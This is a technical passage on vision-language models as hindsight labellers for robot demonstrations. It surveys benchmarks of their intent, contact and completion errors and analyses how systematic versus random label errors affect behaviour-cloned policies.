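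A change in circumstances can distinguish the habit from the goal. If a heavy box blocks the leftmost can, someone working from left to right will probably start with another can, whereas someone who wants the leftmost can gone has a reason to move the box. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) report that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, but they offer a way to resolve the ambiguity for actors whose choices include a known kind of randomness. Skalse and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that behaviour from several tasks reduces the ambiguity.

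The most direct method is to ask the actor, for instance whether they would have minded if a different can had gone. Skalse and colleagues find that comparisons between possible courses of action can reveal much more about a reward than watching an optimal actor. In their idealised setting, unlimited comparisons of short stretches of behaviour determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment, when the errors in those comparisons are random and of a known form. Real people answer only a few questions, and Anscombe's account of intention implies that they may leave out part of what they intended.

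A labeller working from existing recordings cannot move a box to test a guess about intent, and it cannot question a stranger in an internet video. It can still compare recordings made under different conditions, such as days when the person stood somewhere else or the bin was full. This requires knowing which recordings show the same person. A VLM that labels each clip separately cannot use this evidence, even if the dataset contains hundreds of clips from the same operator.

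### Why a wrong guess sounds plausible

A VLM does not normally list goals and calculate their probabilities. Nayak, Shaik and Wang (2026) argue in *Belief-Aware VLM Model for Human-like Reasoning* that VLMs lack an explicit way to represent and update beliefs, so they struggle to follow a person's intent as it changes over a long period. The researchers add a memory that retrieves relevant earlier material and report consistent improvements in answering questions about videos.

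Training nevertheless gives a VLM something like a prior. From pictures and videos paired with text that people wrote, the model learns which descriptions usually accompany a hand, a can and a bin. If the images fit several goals, it will tend to write a common description. Training also makes labels that conflict with the images less likely, so many of the remaining errors should fit the visible scene. This explanation follows from how VLMs learn, but it does not show how often robot labels go wrong for this reason.

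How often people describe a goal is a poor guide to how often they pursue it. People seldom caption a picture "removing the left can", even if an operator in a laboratory did that all afternoon. If a labeller applied the kitchen priors to the laboratory recordings, it would write "throw away a can" every time with an apparent confidence of 57%, but would be right in only 16% of cases. The error would be systematic, and a human reviewer with the same everyday expectations would probably approve the labels.

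A prompt can change which guesses a VLM defaults to. The example images that Sumers and colleagues included in Flamingo's prompt had this effect, as if they had changed the model's prior. Stating in the prompt where a recording comes from and what the operators were practising might help, provided the information is accurate. A prompt that wrongly describes a session of free play as housework would make the VLM more likely to label the play as chores.

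### Testing models on known goals

To test whether a model infers intent, researchers need recordings of people whose goals they know from a source other than the recording. Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues obtained these by having 348 people act out scripts while wearing camera glasses (*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, 2025). Each of the 3,477 recordings shows a situation in which the wearer might want help from a digital assistant. In one script, the wearer puts one item in a recycling bin and has another in front of them, and the scripted goal is to find out whether the second item can be recycled.

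People picked the scripted goal from four similar options 93% of the time, and the best VLM did so 84% of the time. The human figure comes from a selected set of clear recordings, so it may be too high for ordinary video. On the full dataset, GPT-4.1 chose correctly 88% of the time, averaged over questions with similar and dissimilar options. When it had to write the goal itself, as a labeller does, its average score was 55%. A language model graded these written answers, giving one point for very relevant, half a point for borderline and none for irrelevant.

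Some answers earned half a point, and the judge could give full marks to a goal that differed from the script if it suited the situation, so the 55% is not the share of answers that named the right goal. This leniency makes sense for an assistant, since the wearer may welcome a useful suggestion they had not thought of, but in a test of intent it credits plausible wrong answers. Adding speech, calendars and messages, or records of the wearer's earlier behaviour to the images improved the models' answers on recordings where that evidence was relevant, with speech helping most.

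A second benchmark shows a larger gap between people and VLMs but provides less evidence about intent, because only one of its six question categories concerns intended actions. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (Gu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 VLMs on 8,000 questions about real-world videos. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 57% correctly, while 11 people averaged 91%. In a sample of 300 errors, the most common mistakes were about where and when something happened (29%) and about whose viewpoint a question referred to (24%).

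Poor recognition of objects and actions did not explain most of the gap. On 200 simpler questions about things visible in the same frames, six of seven models scored between 70.5% and 86%, at least 32.5 points above their scores on the corresponding benchmark questions. Gu and colleagues also paired questions about physical changes with questions about intent in the same videos, but the small sample showed no clear difference in difficulty. The benchmark's correct answers came from people who had watched the videos, not from the actors. Gu and colleagues say the benchmark does not test private mental states. It measures whether a VLM agrees with observers about visible purposes, so an answer could count as correct even if the actor had a different goal.

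Neither benchmark tests whether a model revises its answer when it receives more evidence. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, using text, which removes the difficulty of recognising actions in a video. They gave language models an exact description of a planning problem, a list of candidate goals and between 10% and 100% of the actions in a plan. The problems include stacking lettered blocks and delivering packages by truck. For comparison, they used a program that counts how many of the actions necessary for each goal have already appeared.

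A model's answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those it rated most likely.

| Share of actions shown | Counting program | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8% | 67.3% | 47.3% | 44.3% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 45.5% | 36.4% |
| 100% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 44.8% |

GPT-4o was no more accurate with the complete plan than with a tenth of it, but its answers became more definite, with the average number of goals it returned falling from 4.1 to 1.8. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relied on its general knowledge and failed to use the additional evidence. The small open model GPT-OSS-20B used that evidence well, so not all language models share this failure.

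The results don't show that GPT-4o favoured the most plausible goal. More than half of the problems with incomplete plans involved lettered blocks, where everyday knowledge gives little reason to prefer one tower over another. GPT-4o may instead have lost track of the blocks, and it also tended to favour the first goal on the list. GPT-OSS-20B wrote several times as much text per problem, so it may have done better because it had more room to work through the actions.

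A labeller could make some of the same individual errors with the three cans. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes treated an intermediate state as the final one, like a labeller that writes "throw away a can" when the person was clearing the table. GPT-5.4 once made the opposite mistake and treated a completed plan as unfinished.

The models' explanations did not reliably show how they had reached their answers. In one case GPT-4o wrote that none of the candidate goals mentioned a certain block, although several did. In another it identified the evidence that separated the goals but gave them all the same score. The prompt asked for the explanation after the scores, so the explanation could not have guided the scores. If a VLM labels a person's intent first and explains the label afterwards, a convincing explanation is little reason to trust the label.

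## Which errors the labellers make

Checking a label against the recording, without relying on the model's explanation, exposes many mistakes, but some wrong labels fit everything the recording shows. The table gives an example of each kind of error for the can recording.

| What is wrong | Wrong label | Could a viewer of the clip detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "Put the bottle in the bin" | Yes, unless the object is tiny or blurred |
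| Motion | "Roll the can into the bin" | Yes, but not from the first and last frames alone |
| Relation between motion and scene | "Put the can next to the bin" | Yes, if the bin and the can are both in view |
| Contact or completion | "Put a can in the bin", although the can fell behind it | Only if the camera shows where the can landed |
| Time boundary | "Throw away a can", for a clip that ends with the can still in the person's hand | Yes, although people may disagree by a few frames |
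| Level of detail | "Move your arm" | The label is visibly true, and whether it is too vague depends on its use |
| Invented purpose | "Make room on the table for dinner" | No |

A single mistake can be of more than one kind. For example, a labeller that confuses left and right misdescribes a spatial relation and may therefore identify the wrong can.

### Objects and movements

VLMs make relatively few mistakes about objects. In *Action Without Interaction*, Harari, Sidorov and colleagues (2025) told Gemini 3 Pro what type of action each of 33 short videos showed, and it named the objects correctly in 97% of them.

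Movements are harder for VLMs to label correctly. *Action Intent as a Bridge* (2026) had annotators check labels that a VLM had written for videos of people handling objects. They judged 96.7% of the instructions and 96.4% of the grasp labels correct, but only 82.4% of the movement labels. The paper calls the grasp and movement labels "action intents", although they describe motion. For robot recordings, it derived these labels from the recorded coordinates, which would not have been possible if they described a purpose.

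In the audit for *NextMe-800* (2026), four annotators checked 613 captions of first-person video. They reported a wrong action or verb in 6.0% of the captions, a wrong object or text in 5.4% and a missing event in 4.7%. Typical mistakes included confusing the left hand with the right. The audit also shows that viewers can miss visible errors. One annotator detected so few of the false captions planted among the real ones that the researchers left that person out of a later analysis.

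Labellers do worse with less input. For *InstructVLA*, GPT-4o annotated 100 robot episodes from three images each, without the original instruction, and did noticeably worse than people. The hindsight labels in *CAST* were only about 60% accurate.

Researchers call invented content a hallucination. *ENACT* (2025) tested whether models can follow the changes an actor causes in a scene. In one of its two tasks, changes GPT-5 missed and changes it invented each made up 41.8% of its errors, while mistaking one object for another made up only 5.4%. *EGOILLUSION* (Seth, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) used 8,000 questions about 1,400 first-person videos to provoke hallucinations, and even strong models such as GPT-4o and Gemini answered only 59% correctly.

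Tests on ordinary footage can overstate how well a labeller recognises movement, because the objects alone often suggest the action. For example, a single frame showing a hand, a can and a bin suggests that someone is throwing the can away. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this clue by pairing videos that have nearly the same objects and background but differ in timing or movement. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in the first video and holds it still in the second. Each pair comes with two questions whose correct answers differ between the videos, so a model that answers a question the same way for both videos must be wrong once.

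The benchmark has 600 pairs of videos, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly for both videos. Random guessing would succeed on 6.3% of pairs. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of more than 20 models, scored 48.2%, and people scored 98.2%. GPT-5 solved 58.3% of the pairs about which event happened, but only 32.4% of those about how it happened, for instance gently or forcefully. The models received one frame per second, which might miss a quick shake. However, Li and colleagues report that more frames or reasoning made little difference, and GPT-5 gained only 3.3 points.

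These pairs are deliberately difficult, so a model that fails half of them will not mislabel half of an ordinary dataset. The weakness still matters for labelling, because "open the drawer" and "close the drawer" can involve the same objects in the same places. *What's the Catch?* (Hradil and Sánchez Villegas, 2026) found a similar weakness in five small open models. The models could usually detect when a frame had been replaced with random noise, with up to 99.6% accuracy. When two neighbouring frames were swapped, no model exceeded 57.4% on any of the four datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

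### Contact, completion and timing

A label such as "pick up the can" is true only if the hand takes hold of the can. Harari and colleagues tested whether models can detect this moment, using 99 clips of ten frames each. In each clip, a hand or object touches or lets go of something once, and the model has to identify the frame. Without examples in the prompt, the models found the exact frame about as often as chance (10%). Gemini 3 Pro came within one frame 42.9% of the time, compared with a little under 30% for random guessing. Two people found the exact frame 43% of the time and came within one frame 81% of the time.

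Harari and colleagues also used clips in which no contact began or ended. Four of the five models still named a frame for every one of these clips and explained their choice. The wording of the published prompt may have encouraged this, since the researchers ask in which frame the interaction ends, which implies that one does. But the two people who judged these clips were still right on about 70% of them.

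*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether models can tell whether a robot has completed its task. It gave 13 models the recording and instruction for each of 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. Three-quarters of the failures were unplanned. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes a model recognises and the share of failures it recognises. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

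Gemini 3 Flash had the highest balanced accuracy, at 0.77. Models did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved, but no model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on precise contact. These tasks are hard partly because the spot that decides the outcome may be only a few dozen pixels wide. Gemini's score rose by 2.3 points when it first chose the relevant region and then judged a video cropped to that region. Cropping corrected 223 judgements but made 160 correct ones wrong.

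Navasardyan and colleagues also read the reasoning of Gemma 4, an open model, and found that it tended to assume success when the evidence was unclear. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, yet Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. It also counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. Its reasoning was longer on average for wrong answers (1,868 characters) than for right ones (1,464). The researchers chose the examples without a fixed procedure, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common each mistake is.

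A hindsight labeller with the same tendency would write "put the apple in the bowl" for the dropped apple and so hide the failure.

The moment of release can be unclear even to people. *Hand-Object Contact Transition Detection in Egocentric Video* (2026) defines it as the first frame where hand and object have separated for good. The hand may stay close to the object after letting go, or hide the point of contact from the camera, so the annotators left out cases where they could not locate the release reliably. For "put the can in the bin", an error of one frame usually doesn't matter, but a clip that ends before the release shows only someone holding a can over a bin.

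### Barrier hits in a racing game

Schmid and Frosio trained an agent to drive in Trackmania using a VLM's answers to three questions, about driving in the middle of the road, moving forward and hitting barriers. In *VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation* (2026), they measured how accurate such answers are. A person watched 5,500 frames of the game, about four and a half minutes of driving, at half speed and pressed the space bar when the answer to a question was yes. Several VLMs answered the same questions with numbers, for five frames at a time.

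The published scores imply that the car was hitting a barrier in about 11% of the frames, or roughly 610 of them. A model that always answered no would therefore be right 89% of the time without finding a single hit. To measure whether a model finds rare events, Schmid and Frosio also report precision and recall. Precision $P$ is the share of the frames marked as hits that really show one, and recall $R$ is the share of the real hits that the model marks. The F1 score combines them:

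$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The table gives the results for barrier hits, with F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column shows the score after a correction that uses human labels.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 56.8% | 91.7% | 70.4 | 76.2 |
| Kimi-k2.5 | 94.6% | 75.0% | 43.2% | 55.3 | 57.6 |
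| Qwen3.5 | 87.9% | 44.6% | 35.0% | 39.3 | 51.9 |
| Nemotron2-12B | 89.7% | 70.3% | 12.4% | 21.3 | 55.6 |
| Nemotron3-Omni | 88.7% | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.4 | 67.4 |

Before the correction, Nemotron3-Omni found about one of the 610 frames that showed a hit. Qwen3.5 found more than a third of them, but its accuracy was lower than Nemotron3-Omni's. ChatGPT-5.4 found most of the hits, but more than 40% of the frames it marked showed no hit.

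The same problem affects models that judge robot attempts. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to detect failures, has a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the attempts in that test were failures. When Navasardyan and colleagues gave it 30 failures and 30 successes, it labelled all the failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the successes as failures.

F1 can also mislead when an event is very common. The car was moving forward in about 87% of the frames, so a model that always answered yes when asked whether it was moving forward would have an F1 of 93.1. ChatGPT-5.4 scored 93.3 on that question, only 0.2 points higher.

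Telling ChatGPT-5.4 which keys the player was pressing raised its F1 for barrier hits from 70.4 to 77.1. It reported fewer false hits, so its precision rose from 56.8% to 77.7%, but it missed more real ones, so its recall fell from 91.7% to 75.7%. Its F1 for judging whether the car was in the middle of the road rose from 81.4 to 88.5. The keys helped other models less. F1 for barrier hits rose from 39.3 to 43.2 for Qwen3.5 and from 21.3 to 27.4 for Nemotron2-12B, whose score for the middle of the road fell slightly.

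The correction relies on connections between the questions. For example, a car that is hitting a barrier is unlikely to be in the middle of the road. For each question $j$, Schmid and Frosio calculated a new answer from the VLM's answers $a_k(t)$ to all three questions at frame $t$:

$$\hat a_j(t)=\sum_{k=1}^{3}w_{kj}\,a_k(t)+b_j.$$

They fitted the weights $w_{kj}$ and the constant $b_j$ to half of the human labels and used the other half to choose the best version, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high. The correction improved every model's F1 for barrier hits. Adding the key presses did not improve ChatGPT-5.4's score further; it was 75.5 with both and 76.2 with the correction alone. Two ways of combining VLM answers without human labels scored much lower, at 21.5 and 0.

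The jump for Nemotron3-Omni, from 0.4 to 67.4, probably came from its answers to the other two questions. Its original answers about hits had almost no correlation with the human labels, and multiplying them by a weight or adding a constant cannot change that. If so, the corrected labels partly record that the car was near the edge of the road, and they could be systematically wrong for a driver who often keeps close to the barrier without touching it.

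Cutting the images to a quarter of their original resolution also lowered ChatGPT-5.4's F1 for barrier hits, from 70.4 to 31.2. Longer sequences of frames lowered the scores, probably because the right answer can change within a sequence. Asking all three questions at once was cheaper but generally less accurate. Optimising the prompts automatically gave mixed results.

The models did much worse on Wreckfest, a game with crowded races and realistic damage. ChatGPT-5.4 scored only 15.7 for barrier hits there, or 21.9 with the correction. In one sequence, a warning about critical damage stayed on screen throughout. Nemotron2-12B treated the warning as evidence that the car had just hit the barrier. Qwen3.5 allowed for the damage being older but missed a real contact with the barrier.

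Schmid and Frosio acknowledge that their reference labels are few and come from a single person. Reaction time may also have affected the labels. With the game at half speed, a person who takes a quarter of a second to press the space bar is two or three frames late, and a collision may last only a few frames. This delay could explain some of the disagreement about barrier hits, but not a recall of 0.2%.

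### Too much detail and invented purpose

A true label can be too vague or too detailed for its use. "Pick up the cup" can be true without mentioning the handle, but it cannot teach a robot to grasp the handle when asked. In *FineVLA*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) selected 47,159 trajectories from ten robot datasets, whose original instructions average 9.3 words. They used a VLM to describe details such as which arm moved, where the gripper touched the object and what path it took. After people corrected the descriptions, they averaged 96.8 words.

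Hu and colleagues also built a test that distinguishes false details from missing ones. They divided descriptions of 500 videos into 11,631 separate facts. A language model compares a new caption with these facts and marks where the caption contradicts a fact, leaves one out or invents something. Their labeller, a VLM trained on the corrected descriptions, scored 82.2% when it wrote captions without access to the original instruction.

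More detail also gives a labeller more chances to be wrong. The test videos have about 23 facts each. If a labeller got each fact right 98% of the time, independently of the others, 63% of its descriptions would be error-free. A viewer could find most of these errors by checking the details one by one, but that takes much longer than checking a four-word instruction.

Some labels describe an accidental movement as a deliberate action. For *Physical Words* (2026), a GPT model divided demonstrations into basic actions, and 95% of a sample of 500 labels agreed with human labels. One source of error was people tapping their fingers on the table during a pause, which the model might label "click". A viewer can reject that label because there is no button. If the model had written "test whether the table is steady", the viewer could not tell from the movement that the label was wrong, because someone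 testing a table might tap it in the same way.

Only some classifications of VLM errors separate mistakes like these from perceptual errors. *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that assist visually impaired people, lists "unjustified inference" separately from errors about objects and positions, and defines it as speculation presented as fact without enough visual evidence.

"Make room on the table for dinner" is an unjustified inference about the can recording. The clip shows the person taking a can from the table, which leaves more room, and nothing in it conflicts with dinner being the reason. A label can also be wrong about intent without mentioning a purpose. For example, "remove the left can" is wrong if the person wanted one can gone and didn't care which. Searching the labels for phrases like "in order to" would therefore miss such errors.

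### What better models could remove

An error of perception contradicts what the recording shows, while an error of inference adds something that cannot be determined from it. If the can visibly falls behind the bin and the labeller writes "put a can in the bin", a careful viewer can correct the label from the same video. If the labeller adds that the person was getting ready for dinner, the viewer cannot tell from the video whether that is true.

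Better models are likely to make fewer perception errors. On *FailBench*, the largest of three Qwen3-VL models, with 8 billion parameters, had a balanced accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.53 for the smallest. On *TimeBlind*, Gemini 3 Pro solved 48.2% of the pairs, and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 43.5%. People find these tests easy, so there is no obvious reason for the gains to stop at this level. Progress on precise contact is less certain, because even the best models in *FailBench* were close to chance on assembly.

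Improving a model's vision may not be enough to prevent these errors. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read particular facts about a video from the internal values of Qwen2.5-VL at successive stages of processing. Some facts, such as how the camera moved, were hard to recover at any stage. Others were recoverable at first but faded in the later layers, where the model's bias towards what usually happens overrode them. A model may therefore describe a reversed video as if it were playing forwards, or report an action that the researchers had cut out. A better image encoder could help with the first problem, but the second requires a model that gives more weight to the video than to what usually happens.

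A wrong label alone does not show what caused it. *Beneath the Scores* (2026) points out that most benchmarks score only the final answer, though a system may look at the wrong moment, observe too little, or reason badly from the right evidence. If a model writes "put a can in the bin" when the can fell behind the bin, any of these could be the reason.

Some errors that look like failures of perception occur because the camera did not capture enough. A short clip of a hand holding a can above a bin may look equally natural played forwards or backwards, so it fits both "put the can in" and "take the can out". *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025) warns that benchmarks with such clips penalise models on questions that people could not answer either. A better model cannot recover the missing information, but a longer clip, another camera angle or the recorded actions might supply it. Four of the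 sources in *FailBench* recorded contact forces or sound, which the tested models did not receive.

Additional recording helps less with identifying intent, and a labeller that sees everything correctly can still name the wrong intent, as in the kitchen example. As VLMs make fewer mistakes about what the video shows, wrong intents will make up a larger share of the remaining errors, unless labellers leave doubtful intents blank. Reviewers who compare labels with the video will find fewer errors, even if the number of wrong intents has not changed.

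## What wrong labels do to the trained policy

How much harm a wrong label does depends on the other recordings with the same label. In behaviour cloning, a policy learns how to respond to an instruction from all the recordings labelled with it. One wrong label among a hundred right ones may have no noticeable effect, but if a labeller makes the same mistake in every similar scene, the policy learns that mistake.

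### One label for several goals

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the log-probability objective has a known optimum. The best policy $\pi^*$ reproduces the frequencies in the data, so $\pi^*(a\mid s,\ell)=P(a\mid s,\ell)$, where $s$ stands for the state the policy observes. Summing over the goals $g$ that the actors had gives

$$P(a\mid s,\ell)=\sum_g P(g\mid s,\ell)\,P(a\mid s,g,\ell).$$

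Now assume that the label adds nothing about the action for someone who already knows the state and the goal. The last factor then becomes $\pi_E(a\mid s,g)$, the way actors with goal $g$ behave in state $s$, and the result is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s,\ell)=\sum_g P(g\mid s,\ell)\,\pi_E(a\mid s,g).$$

The policy for a label is therefore a mixture of behaviours, one for each goal that actors had in recordings with that label. The weight $P(g\mid s,\ell)$ is the share of recordings with label $\ell$ in state $s$ whose actor had goal $g$.

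A wrong-intent label harms the policy only in states where the labelled goal and the person's actual goal require different actions. Suppose 1,000 recordings of the three cans are labelled "clear the table", but in 400 of them the person wanted to remove only one can and stopped after it. The policy learns to reach for a first can equally well from all 1,000. Once that can is in the bin, the policy stops with a probability of 0.4, because the person stopped there in 400 of the 1,000 recordings.

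The effect of wrong labels also depends on the training loss. A policy trained with squared error predicts the average of the recorded actions. If 30% of the recordings labelled "pick up the cup" show an arm reaching for a bottle 40 cm from the cup, the policy will aim 12 cm from the cup, towards the bottle, and may grasp neither object. A policy trained with the log-probability objective or flow matching can represent the two reaches separately.

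### Labels written from the full video

The assumption is reasonable for commands, because a command affects the actor's movements only through the goal the actor adopts. A hindsight labeller has seen the action and usually what came after it, so the label can reveal something about the action that the goal does not. Bayes' rule gives the exact correction:

$$P(a\mid s,g,\ell)=\pi_E(a\mid s,g)\,\frac{P(\ell\mid s,g,a)}{P(\ell\mid s,g)}.$$

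The fraction is greater than one when the labeller is especially likely to write $\ell$ after the action, and less than one when it rarely does.

This can work in the policy's favour. Suppose a labeller writes "remove the left can" whenever only the leftmost can goes into the bin. With the kitchen priors used earlier, only 29% of the people in these recordings specifically wanted the left can gone, so 71% of the labels name the wrong intent. The policy still follows the instruction every time, because every recording with this label shows the left can going into the bin. The simple mixture predicts that the policy reaches for the left can in only 52% of attempts, because people with other intents would have started with that can a third of the time.

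A labeller who watches the full video can also know something the actor did not. For example, one person looking for a spoon opens the first drawer, finds only knives, and then finds the spoon in the second drawer. Another person happens to try the second drawer first. The labeller might write "take the spoon out of the second drawer" for both. If half of all searches start with each drawer, a policy trained on these recordings will open the first drawer half the time when given that instruction. The label correctly describes the outcome, but a competent person given the same instruction would go straight to the second drawer.

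### Lucky outcomes

Labels that depend on the outcome also don't show whether a success was due to luck. Suppose half of the people in a dataset throw a can at the bin from across the room and hit it half the time, while the other half carry the can over and always succeed. The label "put a can in the bin" is true of every carried can and half of the throws. One-third of the recordings with this label show a throw, so a policy that copies these proportions succeeds in only 83% of its attempts, although every recording it learned from shows a success. More data would not help, because the missed throws have other labels and nothing under this label shows that throws can miss.

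A policy that always takes the most likely action would do better here, since most of the successful recordings show someone carrying the can. But if four in five people threw the can, most of the successful recordings would show throws, so the policy would always throw and would miss half the time.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, analyse this problem for agents that learn by supervised learning to produce a requested outcome, such as a particular score. In their simplest example, an agent can take a safe action that always pays 1 or choose between two gambles. One gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The training data contain each action equally often. Of the episodes that paid 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used this gamble, so an agent asked for a payment of 1 gambles a third of the time and averages

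$$\tfrac13\times(-2.5)+\tfrac23\times 1=-0.17.$$

"You Can't Count on Luck" proves that, even with unlimited data, an agent trained to imitate actions labelled with their outcomes can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome doesn't help predict how the environment will respond to the actions. The label "put a can in the bin" breaks this condition, because anyone who knows that a throw received it also knows that the can went in.

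To fix this, they group trajectories by features of the behaviour that do not depend on luck, and label each group with its average score. The table compares an agent trained on these averages with one trained on the scores of individual episodes. The highest possible average in each game is 1.

| Game | Trained on individual scores | Trained on group averages |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling example | −0.02 | 1.00 |
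| Connect Four against a partly random opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a number puzzle | 0.57 | 0.81 |

These labels are numbers, but the same remedy can be applied to labels in words. "Throw the can at the bin" describes what the actor controlled, and it fits both hits and misses. Labelling by intent would not be enough, because the policy needs separate labels for throwing and carrying. If every recording in the example, including the misses, were labelled "put a can in the bin", half of them would show throws and the policy would succeed in 75% of attempts.

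### Random and systematic mistakes

The mixture also shows why two datasets with the same share of wrong labels can produce very different policies. Suppose half of the recordings show someone picking up a cup and half show someone picking up a bottle, with both objects always present. In one dataset, the labeller swaps the two names at random in 30% of the recordings. In another, it swaps them in every dimly lit recording, again 30% of the total, and labels the rest correctly. The table shows how often an ideal policy would pick up the object that the instruction names.

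| Labels | Policy that samples its action | Policy that takes the likeliest action |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100% | 100% |
| 30% swapped at random | 70% | 100% |
| Swapped in dim light only | 100% in bright light, 0% in dim light | 100% in bright light, 0% in dim light |

With random swaps, 70% of the recordings labelled "pick up the cup" still show the cup, so the most likely action is always the right one and the errors do not harm this policy. With the systematic error, all the recordings from dim rooms are mislabelled in the same way, so neither choosing the most likely action nor collecting more data helps.

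An error is systematic for the policy if the policy can observe the situation in which the error occurs. If a reflection near the end of the video misled the labeller, nothing in the earlier frames distinguishes the mislabelled recordings. When the arm has to choose an object, the errors therefore affect the policy in the same way as random swaps would.

Random errors do more harm when one goal is rare. Suppose 800 of 1,000 recordings show a cup being picked up and 200 show a bottle, and the labeller again swaps 30% of the names at random. The label "pick up the bottle" then appears on 140 recordings of the bottle and 240 of the cup. When told to pick up the bottle, a policy that samples its actions does so only 37% of the time, and one that takes the most likely action always picks up the cup. The errors affect the common goal less, since 90% of the recordings labelled "pick up the cup"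 are correct.

Small datasets also weaken the protection. If only five recordings in a given kind of scene have a certain label, and each label has a 30% chance of being wrong, there is a 16% chance that most of them are wrong. With 25 recordings, the chance is about 2%.

A policy that samples its actions is also more likely to fail on longer tasks, because each step is another chance to choose a wrong action. Suppose a computer-use agent needs 20 steps to send an email, and at each step 2% of the recordings with the same label show an action that belongs to another goal, such as deleting the draft. If the agent can't recover from a wrong step and the risks are independent, it finishes about 67% of the time.

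Few experiments test this contrast, and most inject errors at random. *PAVE* (2026) reports one in which the labels are verdicts on a robot's own attempts, not instructions. Flipping 20% of them at random lowered success from 87.0% to 82.7% on one benchmark and from 45.2% to 41.1% on another. *PAVE* warns that systematic errors in rare situations where the robot has to recover from a mistake are a different risk. VLM labels on real recordings can do more harm than this. Xiao and colleagues found that their kitchen robot performed worse when they added ten labels per episode than when they added none.

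### When the policy ignores the instruction

A policy can also learn to disregard its instructions. Mutual information, a standard quantity from information theory, measures how much the instruction tells the policy about the action beyond what the observation $o$ already shows:

$$I(a;\ell\mid o)=H(a\mid o)-H(a\mid o,\ell).$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, and a choice between two equally likely options has one bit of entropy. The formula gives how much knowing the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action. If the result is close to zero, a policy can predict the recorded actions almost as well without the instruction as with it, so training barely teaches it to use the instruction.

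Random label errors reduce the information that labels provide by more than the error rate might suggest. In the example with equally common cups and bottles, a correct label provides one bit about which object the arm will reach for. With 30% of the labels swapped at random, a label provides only 0.12 bits. An ideal policy would still use that information, but a network with limited data and training may not.

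Correct labels can also provide too little information. *LangForce* (2026) points out that

$$I(a;\ell\mid o)\le H(\ell\mid o),$$

so the instruction cannot tell the policy much if the scene already reveals what it is. According to *APT* (2026), this is common in robot datasets, where many frames share one instruction and a visible drawer nearly always goes with opening or closing it. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) likewise concludes that the instruction contributes little information when a dataset is biased in this way. In addition, once a hand has closed on the cup, the image itself shows which object the instruction named, so only the first part of such a recording can teach the policy to listen.

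A labeller can make matters worse even if everything it writes is true. If it writes "move the arm" for every recording, $H(\ell\mid o)$ is zero and the policy learns nothing from the labels about following instructions. A labeller that always falls back on the most common description of a scene has a similar effect, because the label can then be predicted from the scene.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested how much current VLAs depend on their instructions. They ran three models with and without the instructions on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. In LIBERO's Goal tasks, the scene stays the same, and the instruction is the main indication of which task to do.

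| Model | Success with instructions | Success without instructions | Success without instructions on Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |

On the Object tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 98.4% of the time with instructions and 98.2% without them. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) replaced the correct instructions with random sentences. This lowered the success of all four policies it tested, but for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 the drop was large only on the Goal tasks.

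A test can hide the damage from wrong labels when the scene alone shows which task is expected, because the policy can then succeed without relying on the instruction. In *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026) swapped 30% of LIBERO's instructions. Removing suspect recordings before training raised success on Goal from 58.7% to 77.5% but did not improve it on Object.

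Fang and colleagues wrote 50 new tasks for LIBERO's existing scenes to test whether models follow instructions or just recognise scenes. Each task is feasible, but the model had little or no training on it in that scene. π0.5 touched the object named in the instruction in 30.8% of attempts and completed the requested task in 13.2%. In 60.9% of attempts, it completed the task it had learned for that scene instead. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4% of attempts and the learned one in 78.6%.

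Lack of skill only partly explains these failures. In one group of tasks, removing the original task's object from the scene raised the three models' average success from 20% to 40%, with the instructions unchanged. The failures can also occur when the labels are correct. Fang and colleagues trace them mainly to skewed data, in which each scene has demonstrations of only a few of the things a robot could do there.

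They describe the policy with another form of Bayes' rule:

$$P(a\mid o,\ell)\propto P(a\mid o)\,P(\ell\mid a,o).$$

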